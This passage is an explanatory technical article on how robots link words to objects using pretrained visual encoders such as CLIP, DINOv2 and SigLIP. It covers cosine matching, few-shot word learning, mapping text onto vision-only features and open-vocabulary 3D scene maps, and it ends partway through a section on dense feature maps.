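# Linking words to objects in robots with pretrained visual features, and where the link fails

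## How a robot links a word to an object

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions have to connect the words to the objects in front of the camera. Robotics researchers call this grounding. In its narrow and most testable sense, grounding means picking the right object for a phrase, or the right word for an object. For example, if a person asks for "the red mug" and the table holds a red mug, a blue mug and a red bowl, the robot has to use both words to identify the object before it can plan any movement.

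Many robots now link words to objects using foundation models, which a developer trains once on very broad data and other people reuse for many tasks. The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) dates the start of this practice in robotics to 2021 and 2022. Identifying the correct category is still only part of the task. Quartey (2026) points out in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* that several books in a room may match "red book", and a detector that correctly finds a book can still select the wrong one.

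### One classifier for each word

Before foundation models, a robot typically learned a separate classifier for each descriptive word. *A Joint Model of Language and Perception for Grounded Attribute Learning* (Matuszek, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2012) defined the task as selecting, from the objects in a scene, the subset that a sentence describes. The system filmed toys on a table with a depth camera and divided the image into one segment per object. It computed colour features from each segment's colour values and shape features from its depth values. The classifier for each attribute then gave the probability that an object had that attribute. A parser turned a sentence about an orange cube into the logical expression "colour is orange and shape is cube", and the system selected the objects that passed both tests. On the table with the mugs, "red" would match the red mug and the bowl,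 and "mug" would match the two mugs, so only the red mug would pass both tests.

The system could learn new words after its initial training. The team collected 1,003 descriptions of 142 scenes, covering six colours and six shapes. They trained the system on six of these attributes with full labels, and it then had to learn the other six from sentences and the objects a person had pointed at. On new scenes, 82% of the objects it selected were correct, and it found 71% of those it should have selected, for an F1 score of 76%. In a sample run, the newly learned colour classifiers were 97% accurate and the shape classifiers 74%, and cubes and cylinders were sometimes hard to tell apart. *Sampling Approach Matters* (2020) notes that shape is harder than colour because it varies with the viewing angle.

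Every new word, however, needed its own classifier and its own examples, and the designers had to decide in advance what kinds of attribute exist. Pillai, Matuszek and Ferraro (2021), in *Neural Variational Learning for Grounded Language Acquisition*, describe a baseline in which even the word "arch" has a colour classifier, alongside its shape and object classifiers. They replaced the three with a single classifier per word, which takes one compressed feature of the whole object as input. The average F1 score rose from 0.674 to 0.754 for object names and from 0.61 to 0.69 for shapes, but fell from 0.792 to 0.611 for colours. Over all words, the two designs scored nearly the same (0.719 and 0.722). The fixed categories were limiting, but they helped with colour words because a classifier that receives only colour values cannot mistake a difference in shape for a difference in colour.

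Computer vision in general had the same problem on a larger scale. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), who built the model CLIP at OpenAI, started from the observation that standard systems predict a fixed set of categories and need new labelled data for anything else. Such labels are expensive. According to OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement, ImageNet, one of the largest labelled collections, took more than 25,000 workers to annotate 14 million images for 22,000 categories. Even those categories don't cover most of the phrases a person might use in a kitchen.

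### Encoders and features

Foundation models replace the list of classifiers with a comparison of vectors. An encoder is the part of a model that turns an image or text into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. This vector is called a feature or an embedding, and the space of all such vectors is called the latent space. The closer two vectors are in that space, the more similar the model has learned to treat their inputs, though a person may judge their similarity differently.

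One image can yield many features. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained vision transformers that divide a picture into a grid of small squares, or patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 of them. The network adds one extra element, the class token, which gathers information from the entire image. It outputs one whole-image feature and 196 patch features, each a list of 384 numbers in the smallest model. The whole-image feature of the table mixes both mugs, the bowl and the tabletop, so the robot needs a separate feature for each object to choose among them. Each patch feature corresponds to a location in the image, and a few of them may cover just the handle.

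Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) found in *DINOv3* that a large model's whole-image feature kept improving at classification, but after roughly 200,000 training steps its patch features got worse at marking out objects, as more and more unrelated patches came to have similar features. The team had to add a training stage to repair this. How well an encoder classifies photographs is therefore weak evidence of how well it can locate a handle.

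Robots often use such an encoder frozen, meaning with no further training. One pass through the network can then serve several tasks, which saves computation. However, no later component can recover a detail that the encoder has discarded.

CLIP and DINO, the two most common families of encoder in this field, differ in their training data. CLIP learns from captioned images, while DINO learns from images without captions or labels. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, to predict which caption goes with which image. As a result, a photograph of a red mug and the words "a red mug" are represented in the same latent space. Caron and colleagues trained DINO by giving two copies of the network different crops of the same image and training one copy, the student, to reproduce the output of the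 other, the teacher. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones, so the student has to produce an output that fits the whole mug even from a crop that shows little more than the handle. The resulting features group similar images well enough that Caron and colleagues correctly classified 78.3% of ImageNet test images by comparing each with its nearest labelled neighbours, using a small frozen model. However, DINO's latent space does not include words, so linking words to its features requires labelled examples or a text encoder trained afterwards. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) lists about 1.3 million training images for the first DINO and 142 million for its successor, DINOv2. Because CLIP and DINO also differ in the amount of training data, a difference in their performance may not come from the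 captions alone.

### Matching the phrase with the object

With a shared space, linking "the red mug" to an object becomes a short calculation. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. Suppose, with invented vectors of three numbers, that the text encoder gives "the red mug" the vector t = (1, 2, 2), and that the image encoder gives the red mug r = (6, 3, −2) and the blue mug b = (6, 2, −3). The length of t is 3, and r and b both have length 7. Then:

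- red mug: t · r = 6 + 6 − 4 = 8, so the cosine is 8/21, about 0.38
- blue mug: t · b = 6 + 4 − 6 = 4, so the cosine is 4/21, about 0.19

The robot picks the red mug. The margin, which is the score of the best candidate minus the score of the runner-up, is 0.19.

A cosine of 0.38 is ordinary for a matching image and text in CLIP, although the maximum is 1. *Mitigate the Gap* (2024) reports average cosines between 0.38 and 0.47 for images and their own captions on five datasets, which corresponds to angles of 61 to 68 degrees. These scores are low because image vectors and text vectors form separate clusters in the shared space, as *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) shows, and two images tend to score higher with each other than either does with a text. Likewise, in the invented example, the cosine between the two mugs is 48/49, or 0.98, far above either mug's score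 with the phrase. A rule that accepted only matches above 0.5 would reject the right mug.

The scale of the scores also means little. *CLIPScore* (2021), which uses CLIP to grade image captions, multiplies every cosine by 2.5 to make the scores easier to read. With that scaling, the two mugs would score 0.95 and 0.48, and the robot would make the same choice.

High scores can go with a fragile choice. Let another image encoder, paired with the same phrase vector, give the red mug (2, 3, 6) and the blue mug (3, 2, 6). The cosines are now 20/21 and 19/21, about 0.95 and 0.90, with a margin of only 0.05. If poor light lowered the red mug's score by 0.10 and left the other unchanged, this robot would fetch the blue mug, while the robot with the lower scores would still be right. (The comparison is fair only if the scores of both encoders fluctuate by similar amounts, which someone would have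 to measure.)

The margin also can't show whether the named object is present. If a person has already taken the red mug away, some other object still ranks first. To report that there is no red mug, the robot needs a threshold on the absolute score. That score has no fixed meaning, so an engineer has to set the threshold for each encoder and perhaps for each kind of phrase.

The same calculation can compare one phrase with several objects, as above, or one object with several phrases. Radford and colleagues used CLIP in the second way, choosing the best match for each image from a list of category names. The procedure is called zero-shot matching because they did no training on the categories in question. The term covers direct comparison of text and image vectors in either direction.

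A robot that names objects correctly may still fail to find the one it is asked for. Suppose the blue mug has a cosine of 0.24 with the phrase "the blue mug" and 0.19 with "the red mug". Asked to name the object, the robot correctly picks the phrase with the higher score. Asked for the red mug when only the blue mug and the bowl are on the table, it may hand over the blue mug, because 0.19 may still be higher than the bowl's score. Finding an object on a kitchen table can also require telling two mugs apart, which is rarely needed in a naming test with a thousand categories, where most of the alternatives to a mug are things like dogs and lorries.

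### Viewpoint, rotation and background

The vectors r and b each came from one picture, but what a robot sees changes as it moves. Three kinds of change matter most for the features. A change of viewpoint shows the camera another side of the object, and the mug's handle may disappear behind its body. A rotation turns either the image or the object. Turning the image in its own plane leaves the same surfaces visible, but tipping a mug on its side can bring its base into view. A change of background alters the surroundings but not the object.

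Ordinary photographs mix these changes, so experimenters separate them artificially. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) uses 3D models of objects turned about each of three axes, and a separate set of images in which the object stays still and only the background turns, two degrees at a time. Separating the changes matters because their combined effect is large. ObjectNet's 50,000 photographs vary rotation, viewpoint and surroundings more than ImageNet does, and recognition models of the time did about 40 to 45% worse on them, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports that cutting out the object and discarding the rest of the scene raised performance by around 20 to 30%. Clutter explained much of the loss, but a gap of at least 15% remained. Those models had learned from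 ImageNet labels, and their figures do not apply to CLIP or DINO.

Two terms describe how a feature responds to such a change. Let f be the encoder, x the image and R a turn. The feature is invariant if f(Rx) = f(x), so turning the mug leaves the vector unchanged. It is equivariant if f(Rx) = R′f(x), where R′ is a fixed rule that corresponds to R. For example, an arrow from the centre of the mug to its handle turns by 90 degrees when the mug does, so the new arrow shows how far the mug has turned. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SAVLA*, treat invariance as the special case of equivariance in which R′ changes nothing. In everyday use, "equivariant" implies that the feature does change, and *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) accordingly requires a model both to recognise the same content in two images and to identify the transformation between them.

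In a search for similar images, an invariant feature gives a tilted mug nearest neighbours that are mugs in all sorts of positions, while an equivariant feature gives it mugs with a similar tilt. Real encoders fall in between. In the retrieval tests of *EquiCaps* (2025), most of the mainly invariant methods still returned some neighbours in similar poses, so their features had kept some information about rotation.

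A robot needs both properties, one for matching and one for grasping. The phrase "the red mug" applies whichever way the handle points, so the feature used for matching should depend little on the handle's direction. It need not be strictly invariant, because the choice of object stays the same as long as the margin is above zero. To grasp the mug by its handle, however, the robot needs to locate the handle. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) describes AnyMug, a system that expresses both the depth image and the gripper's movement in coordinates attached to the mug, so that its policy (the learned function from observations and instructions to actions) does not have to learn a new movement for every placement.

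In a policy built by Li and colleagues, the action component receives both features from a frozen vision-language model, which it treats as invariant to rotation, and reference points that rotate with the scene. On LIBERO-Goal, a group of simulated tasks, average success under rotation rose from 41.5% for the baseline policy to 90.4%. Because the system first estimates the rotation and warps the main camera image back to a standard view, this result does not show that the frozen features are invariant by themselves. It does suggest how much performance a policy can lose when no part of it accounts for rotation.

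When a robot comes back with the wrong mug, or with none, the fault can therefore lie in the features, the matching or the movement. The features may lack the information, for example if the encoder hardly distinguishes the two colours in dim light. Alternatively, the features may contain the information, but their cosine similarity with the phrase may not reflect it. A small classifier trained on the same frozen features (a probe) could then still tell the mugs apart. Or the robot may match the phrase to the right mug but fail to grasp it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Physical AI*, where they class the choice of a wrong cup as a failure of grounding and a missing handle as a lack of spatial detail. The three faults need different remedies, because better matching cannot restore a colour that the encoder lost, and neither a better encoder nor better matching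 will correct a gripper that closes beside the handle.

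## Three ways to attach words to pretrained visual features

A robot can match a phrase to an object by comparing a vector for the phrase with the object's visual feature. Developers can get the phrase's vector in three ways. They can train an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned images, as OpenAI did with CLIP. They can collect a few labelled objects and use their features to compute a vector, or a small classifier, for the word. Or they can keep a vision-only encoder such as DINOv2 frozen and train a component that maps text into its feature space. The choice determines how much data a new word needs and which visual details the word can refer to.

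### Training on images and captions together

In each step of CLIP's training, the two encoders turn a batch of B images and their B captions into vectors. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, and let a be a scale learned during training. The contrastive loss is:

L = −(1/2B) Σᵢ [ log( exp(a·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(a·sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(a·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(a·sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The fraction in the first logarithm is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image i, out of all captions in the batch. The fraction in the second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption i. Suppose a batch holds only two pairs, and a photograph of a red mug has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with "a blue mug". With a = 100, the right caption gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.993. Raising both cosines by 0.2 would not change this probability, because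 the loss depends only on differences between scores. This is one reason a threshold on CLIP scores is hard to set.

SigLIP, which Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), treats every combination of image and caption as a separate yes-or-no question:

L = −(1/B) Σᵢ Σⱼ log( 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢⱼ(a·sᵢⱼ + b))) )

Here zᵢⱼ is +1 if image i and caption j belong together and −1 if they don't, and b is a learned offset. With the invented values a = 100 and b = −12, a cosine of 0.15 gives a probability of 0.95 and a cosine of 0.10 gives 0.12. Each pair's result no longer depends on the rest of the batch, so several processors can each work on part of the batch without first adding up scores over all of it. The probability also gives a robot a more natural starting point for its threshold. However, it reflects how well a caption fits compared with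 mostly unrelated captions from the web, and telling a red mug from a blue one is much harder.

SigLIP 2 (Tschannen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sigmoid loss and adds several other training tasks. A text decoder learns to write captions and to describe regions of the image, and the image encoder learns to match a teacher's output from partial views, much as DINO does, and to predict the features of hidden patches. These additions are meant to improve the patch features, which a loss on whole images and whole captions trains only indirectly. There is some indirect evidence that they help. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, joined the features of several such encoders to those of DINOv3 and trained a classifier on 16 images per category. DINOv3 added 6.5 percentage points of accuracy to CLIP, 3.3 to SigLIP and 2.4 to SigLIP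 2, so SigLIP 2 seems to lack less of what DINOv3 supplies. (The three models also differ in their training data.)

The great advantage of joint training is that a new word or phrase needs no examples, only one pass through the text encoder. But the training itself requires hundreds of millions of captioned images and a great deal of computation. In *DINOv2 Meets Text*, Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024) trained a large CLIP model from scratch on their own data, and it took 110 hours on 128 A100 processors to reach 79.0% on ImageNet.

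Captions also limit what the encoders learn. Representing a detail lowers either loss only if it helps tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. If no caption mentions which way a mug's handle points, representing that direction does not lower the loss. Captions do mention colour, but in a random batch of 32,000 pairs the word "mug" alone rules out nearly every other caption, so getting the colour right lowers the loss only slightly more.

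Web captions are also often poor descriptions. Jose and colleagues found captions such as "click to enlarge" in their data, and noticed that captions often contain "people" but rarely "person". In ADE20K, a collection of photographs with a category name for every region, they replaced the official names with the closest words in the learned space. This raised the score by 2.1 points without changing the images or the model. A robot that fails on one wording may therefore succeed on a more common one.

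### Learning a word from labelled examples

A person can also supply the link by showing the robot some objects and naming them. The encoder stays frozen, and it needs no text side at all. Let z be the feature of a new object. Three simple rules turn the labelled features into a decision:

- The prototype rule averages the n examples of each word, p = (z₁ + … + zₙ)/n, and chooses the word whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity with z.
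- The nearest-neighbour rule chooses the word of the single example most similar to z, or takes a vote among the k most similar ones.
- A linear classifier learns a weight vector w and an offset b for each word and chooses the word with the highest value of w · z + b.

The rules can disagree on the same examples. A feature with only two numbers and length 1 is a point on a circle, so an angle describes it fully. Suppose three mugs lie at 0, 10 and 80 degrees (the last one photographed from above), three bowls lie at 50, 60 and 70 degrees, and a new object lies at 78 degrees. The mug prototype is at about 28 degrees and the bowl prototype at 60, so the prototype rule labels the object "bowl". The nearest example is the mug at 80 degrees, so the nearest-neighbour rule labels it "mug". A linear classifier can separate all six examples, and the boundary with the widest possible gap crosses the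 circle at about 75 degrees, so it also labels the object "mug". Averaging reduces the influence of the unusual view on the prototype, which hurts here but would help if the mug at 80 degrees were a labelling mistake.

The three methods also differ in what they store and how they add words. A prototype method stores one vector per word, and adding a word doesn't change the others. The nearest-neighbour rule has to store every example. A linear classifier has to be refitted for each new word, but this is fast once the features exist. Bensaid and colleagues needed 4.5 seconds on one consumer graphics card for 1,000 categories with 16 images each.

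Across eleven collections of photographs, including aircraft, pets, flowers and textures, linear classifiers using frozen DINOv3 features and no text averaged 62.0% accuracy with one image per category, 78.9% with four, 83.1% with eight and 86.2% with sixteen. CLIP, given only the category names, averaged 65.3%. For these encoders, one example per category gave slightly lower accuracy than the name alone, and four gave considerably higher accuracy. Accuracy for a single word can differ from these averages, depending on the kind of word.

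A robot with a joint encoder can use a name and examples at once. Bensaid and colleagues assume that the images of a category scatter around an unknown centre with variance σ², and that the text vector misses the same centre with variance τ². The best estimate of the centre from n images with average x̄ and the text vector t is then:

m = (n·x̄ + κ·t) / (n + κ), where κ = σ²/τ²

The name counts as κ additional images. Because image and text vectors form separate clusters, the team first subtracts each cluster's average. The best κ was 4 for CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. With four examples of "mug", the name and the images therefore have equal weight, and with sixteen the name has one fifth of the total weight. For DINOv2 with a small text component trained on 12 million captions, the best κ was 1. A text vector is therefore most useful when there are few examples and the text and image vectors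 are well aligned.

The weights of a linear classifier can also help train the link between a text encoder and images. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) took the weight vectors of a classifier trained on ImageNet-21K, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, and added them to a training set of ordinary image-caption pairs. This improved zero-shot accuracy with every alignment method tested. The single vector for each category name apparently carries much the same information as a set of pictures of that category.

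### Mapping text onto a vision-only space

DINOv2 has good patch features but no text encoder. Locked-image tuning, or LiT (Zhai and colleagues, 2022), adds one by training a text encoder with CLIP's contrastive loss while the image encoder stays frozen. Because the image vectors are fixed, training moves the text vectors toward the image vectors they match.

Jose and colleagues applied LiT to DINOv2 and compared it with a CLIP model trained for the same number of steps. LiT named the main object correctly in 78.8% of ImageNet images, against 73.0% for the CLIP model. But when given a full caption from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, LiT ranked the correct image first 30.2% of the time, against 38.0% for the CLIP model. LiT's frozen image encoder can't adapt to what captions describe, and LiT matches text to a single feature for the whole image, so the patches have no direct link to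 text.

Their own method, dino.txt, changes both. It joins the whole-image feature to the average of the patch features and aligns the text with the combined vector, so that every patch contributes to the match. It also adds two trainable layers on top of the frozen encoder, which alone raised retrieval from 35.1% to 42.1%. With a larger text encoder and better-balanced data, dino.txt reached 81.4% on ImageNet and 45.4% in retrieval, below SigLIP's 51.1% in retrieval. Training took 19 hours on 128 processors, compared with 110 hours for CLIP on the same hardware, but this excludes the time spent training DINOv2. It also still required 650 million pairs per pass.

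Talk2DINO needs far less new training. Barsellotti, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *Talking to DINO*, kept both DINOv2 and CLIP's text encoder frozen and trained only a small map between them:

ψ(t) = W₂ · tanh(W₁ · t + b₁) + b₂

Here t is CLIP's text vector, and the matrices W₁ and W₂ together have about a million entries. DINOv2 has several attention heads, each of which highlights a different part of the image. During training, the method averages the patch features in each head's highlighted area, keeps the average that best fits the caption, and applies the contrastive loss to it. For a caption about a mug on a desk, the selected area can be the mug, even though no one outlined it. About 80,000 captioned images were enough for this training, but the method relies on the language ability CLIP gained from its own, much larger training.

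Both methods do best at labelling regions. The usual score is mean intersection over union, which is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area they cover together, averaged over categories. The table gives this score in percent for the large version of each model. The first three rows are from Jose and colleagues, and the last is from Barsellotti and colleagues.

| Model | What links text and image | ADE20K | Pascal VOC |
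|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | both encoders trained together | 6.0 | 24.8 |
| SigLIP | both encoders trained together | 9.1 | 30.3 |
| dino.txt | new text encoder and two added layers on frozen DINOv2 | 20.6 | 62.1 |
| Talk2DINO | small map from CLIP's text encoder to frozen DINOv2 | 21.1 | 87.1 |

This is a large difference for a robot that has to locate a mug. The scores on ADE20K are still low, and imprecise outlines explain only part of that. When Jose and colleagues gave dino.txt perfect outlines, the score rose to only 38.9. The remaining errors were wrong names, such as "shower" for a bathroom wall. This suggests that the patch features also contain some information about the surroundings.

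The choice of image encoder matters a lot. When Barsellotti and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with the original DINO in the medium-sized version of Talk2DINO, the ADE20K score fell from 21.1 to 4.5. With CLIP's image encoder, the score was 3.8, even though the text vectors also came from CLIP.

A third variant keeps an image encoder and a text-only language model frozen and trains small layers, called projectors, on top of them. *With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the STRUCTURE Guide You* (2025) presents one such method, STRUCTURE, for cases where captioned images are scarce. *ReLATE* (2026) linked DINOv2 to the language model RoBERTa and reported average retrieval scores of 44.7% for STRUCTURE, 47.0% for FreezeAlign and 59.3% for its own method, also called ReLATE. When Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model trained to continue text, replaced RoBERTa, the scores fell to 21.8%, 19.6% and 53.2%.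 Retrieval therefore depends heavily on how the projector uses the image and text spaces and on how well the text encoder summarizes a sentence in one vector.

### Why a small map can be enough

A map with a million weights can't store a separate translation for every phrase. It can work only if the two spaces are already arranged similarly, so that things with similar descriptions also look alike to the image encoder. Talk2DINO's results suggest that they are, since its ADE20K score dropped only from 21.1 to 20.1 with a purely linear map. But Talk2DINO uses CLIP's text encoder, which learned from images, so its space could be expected to reflect visual similarity. Projectors that start from a text-only language model are a better test, and they raise the question of how an image encoder that has never seen a caption could come to arrange things as language does.

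Image-only models may pick up some language from writing in their training pictures. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues tested this in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (October 2026), using 1,481 words and names and 80 made-up words. They rendered each one on 96 background photographs. For each image, they made a control with the same background but a scrambled patch in place of the letters, and subtracted the control's feature from the word image's feature. They then averaged these differences over the backgrounds and subtracted the mean of the whole vocabulary to get one vector per word.

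They then checked, for 60 countries, whether the capital was among the ten items nearest to the country out of 1,560 others. DINOv3-H, the second-largest DINOv3 model, succeeded for 60% of the pairs, CLIP-B for 55% and DINOv2-G for none, where chance is 0.6%. DINOv3-H's lead over CLIP-B is three pairs, which is within the margin of error, but the gap between the two DINO generations is clear. DINOv3-H and CLIP-B did much worse on synonyms, finding 6% and 20%, while text encoders given the same words as text found about 70%.

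The features of written words were also often close to those of the objects they name, even without a trained map between words and pictures. For 200 category names, the correct category was among the ten closest of 1,000 for 64.5% of the names with DINOv3-H and 85.5% with CLIP-B. The result held when the team averaged only over object photographs without detectable writing.

That check does not remove writing from the training images, which came mainly from public Instagram posts. A sign or a screenshot can show "Germany" and "Berlin" together, and the model could learn the association from such text much as a language model does. Gjølbye and colleagues do not establish where the association comes from. "Trained on images alone" therefore means trained without captions, but the images can still contain language.

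This ability can't explain why dino.txt and Talk2DINO work, because both use DINOv2, which showed no such structure for written words. They must work because of how DINOv2 arranges its features for the objects themselves.

Huh and colleagues offered a general one in 2024. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that models trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow. Their main measure compares neighbours. For each of n image-caption pairs, take the k nearest images according to the image model, Nᵢ, and the k nearest captions according to the language model, Mᵢ, and count how many pairs appear in both lists:

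agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᵢ ∩ Mᵢ| / k

On 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia, better language models agreed more with DINOv2.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest support so far, aligning image and text spaces without any matched pairs. The method groups the images and the captions separately into 30 clusters each, then looks for the pairing of clusters that best preserves the similarities among them. Starting from this rough match, it alternates between matching individual items and computing the rotation that best aligns the matched items.

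Across 21 combinations of models on COCO, an average of 15.4% of the candidates were closer than the true match, compared with 50% for random matching and 0.06% for CLIP. One combination correctly classified 79.6% of the images in CIFAR-10, which has ten broad categories such as cat and lorry, but the average over all combinations was 47.4%. A robot searching 1,000 captions this way would rank about 150 wrong ones ahead of the right one, so the method might distinguish a mug from a lorry but would probably not distinguish a red mug from a blue one.

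*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original evidence showed only this coarse agreement. In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection, and two models may agree on them simply because nothing closer is available. When ten neighbours were compared, agreement between DINOv2 and a language model was 0.135 in the small collection and 0.008 among 15 million items. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 as the collections grew, so size alone does not eliminate agreement. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, agreement between image and text stayed stable. Longer captions helped, but only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap.

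Two other studies disagree about what is shared. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wide and deep networks get higher similarity scores even for unrelated data. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, the trend towards global similarity largely disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours remained. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that the global measures compared distances, whereas the neighbour measure compared only which items are related. They connected all items in each space by the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that both spaces share. By that measure, the overall layouts of larger models are also more alike, but their exact distances match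 much less closely.

These findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Koepke and colleagues point out that the "local" neighbourhoods of Gröger and colleagues were again about 1% of a small collection, the scale at which everyone finds agreement. Image and language models share a coarse layout of categories, but the case that they also share a fine structure is weak. A projector can therefore use the coarse layout to place "mug" near mugs after few examples. It has to learn the difference between two similar mugs from captions that mention that difference, or from labelled examples.

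### Letting the phrase change the image features

All the methods so far compare two finished vectors. The encoder computes the image feature before it is given a phrase, so the same feature is used for every phrase, and it tends to describe whatever dominates the picture. Other models combine the phrase with the image earlier.

Grounding DINO is a detector that draws boxes around the objects a phrase describes. It exchanges information between text and image features in several layers and uses the text to select candidate regions. It is named after a detector called DINO, which is unrelated to the image encoder of the same name. Vision-language models feed image features into a language model together with the words of the question. In both approaches, the text affects processing well before the model produces an answer, but the image encoder runs without it.

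Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, put the text inside the encoder. Their model, SteerViT, adds a layer to every second block of a frozen DINOv2 in which each patch draws on the words of the phrase. If Z stands for the patch features and H for the word features, the added step is:

Z′ = Z + tanh(α) · attention(Z, H)

The learned number α starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly like DINOv2. During training, the model learns to mark the patches that a phrase refers to. Training the 21 million new weights on 162,000 images with 2.28 million phrases took about 84 hours on one H100 processor.

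To measure the benefit, the team inserted small objects into photographs of six scenes, for example a fruit bowl into kitchens. Given one kitchen with a fruit bowl, the model had to find another. DINOv2 succeeded in 43.7% of cases, because kitchens look alike whatever objects are in them, while SteerViT succeeded in 96.0%. Adding CLIP's text vector to its image vector improved the result by 0.02 points. A version of SteerViT that added information from the phrase to the patches only after the encoder's last layer reached 93.3%, so most of the gain did not require text deep inside the encoder.

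The depth at which text is added mattered more for recognising a particular object, such as one person's mug among other mugs. DINOv2 scored 29.6 out of 100. SteerViT scored 27.9 when the prompt was just "mug" and 58.1 with a detailed description. With the same description, the version that adds text after the last layer scored 36.6. The phrase can bring out details that are present in the early layers but faint in the final feature, if it names them.

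This gain requires more computation at run time. With finished vectors, a robot encodes its image of the table once and can then compare it with a thousand phrases using almost no further computation. SteerViT has to process the image again for every new phrase, so a robot cannot store its features in advance for requests that nobody has made yet. One compromise is to use the faster vector comparison to make a shortlist, then apply the phrase-dependent encoder only to the shortlist. ELIP, an image-search method that Ruthardt and colleagues cite, re-ranks its results this way.

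## From image features to objects and maps

An encoder describes images, but a robot fetching a red mug needs to know which object to fetch and where it is. If the mug is in another room, the robot also has to remember it from earlier images. Many systems therefore build an open-vocabulary map, a 3D map whose points or objects carry features that the robot can search with free text. They start from colour images, a depth value for each pixel, and the camera's position and orientation (its pose). A typical system segments each image, encodes the segments, projects them into 3D and merges those that belong to the same object. It can then compare each object's features with any phrase.

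### From pixels to mapped objects

Gu, Kuwajerwala and colleagues (2023), in *ConceptGraphs*, begin with Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects without naming them. CLIP then turns each outlined region into a feature. The encoder can receive a rectangular crop, which shows the mug with some of the table, or a masked image, in which everything except the mug is blank. Werby, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Open-Vocabulary 3D Scene Graphs for Language-Grounded Robot Navigation*, use both, together with the whole frame. Their system, HOV-SG, adds the three features with weights that sum to 1:

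f = w₁·f(frame) + w₂·f(crop) + w₃·f(masked crop)

A crop supplies context, but its feature can change when the object's surroundings change. *The Bare Necessities* (2024) tested crops with and without masked images, using perfect outlines and 1,687 possible labels. A single crop, 1.5 times the size of the object's bounding box, gave the right label for 11% of objects. Adding masked images improved this by 3% but raised the encoding time per view from 78 to 314 milliseconds.

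Depth and pose then place the region in the room. For a pixel (u, v) with depth d, a camera with focal length F and image centre (u₀, v₀) gives the position:

X = d(u − u₀)/F, Y = d(v − v₀)/F, Z = d

Suppose F is 600 pixels, the centre is (320, 240), and a pixel on the mug lies at (440, 240) with a depth of 1.5 metres. The point is then 0.30 metres to the right of the camera's axis and 1.5 metres ahead, and the camera pose converts this into room coordinates. If the mask extends past the mug's edge, the extra pixels have the depth of the wall behind it and become points on the wall. Gu and colleagues remove such stray points by clustering.

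When the robot sees a region from a new place, the system has to decide whether it belongs to an object already in the map. Gu and colleagues add two scores for each candidate object. The first is the share of the region's points that have a neighbour in the object within 2.5 centimetres. The second is the cosine similarity c between the region's feature and the object's, rescaled to (c + 1)/2. If the highest total is above 1.1, the system merges the region with that object. Otherwise, it starts a new object.

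The rule depends heavily on geometry. Two regions merge when their overlap exceeds 0.6 − c/2, where c is the cosine between their features. Regions with a cosine of 0.7 need an overlap above 25%, while regions with a cosine of 0.98, like the red and blue mugs in the first section's invented example, need only 11%. If two mugs 8 centimetres wide touch, about 30% of the side of each lies within 2.5 centimetres of the other. A robot that has mapped the red mug and only later sees the blue one beside it could therefore merge the two, and the combined feature would fit neither colour well.

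The last step is to find the object that a phrase describes. The simplest method is zero-shot matching, which uses CLIP to compare the phrase with every object's feature. Gu and colleagues also tried having a vision-language model caption each object from up to ten views and GPT-4 read the captions. In a laboratory scan, both methods answered all ten plain descriptions correctly. CLIP correctly answered four of the ten requests that named only a use, such as something to hold a broken zip together, and none of the ten that excluded something, such as a drink other than soda. GPT-4 answered all twenty correctly. However, people who checked the captions in another set of scenes judged only 71% of them correct, and a wrong caption can mislead GPT-4.

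### Points, fields and graphs

Systems differ most in where they keep the features. *OpenLex3D* (Kassab, Morin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes dense maps, which have a feature everywhere, from maps of objects. ConceptFusion and OpenScene are dense maps that store a feature for every point of a point cloud. *Lexicon3D* (Man, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a common way to compute such features, which is to project each 3D point into all the images that show it and average the features at the matching pixels.

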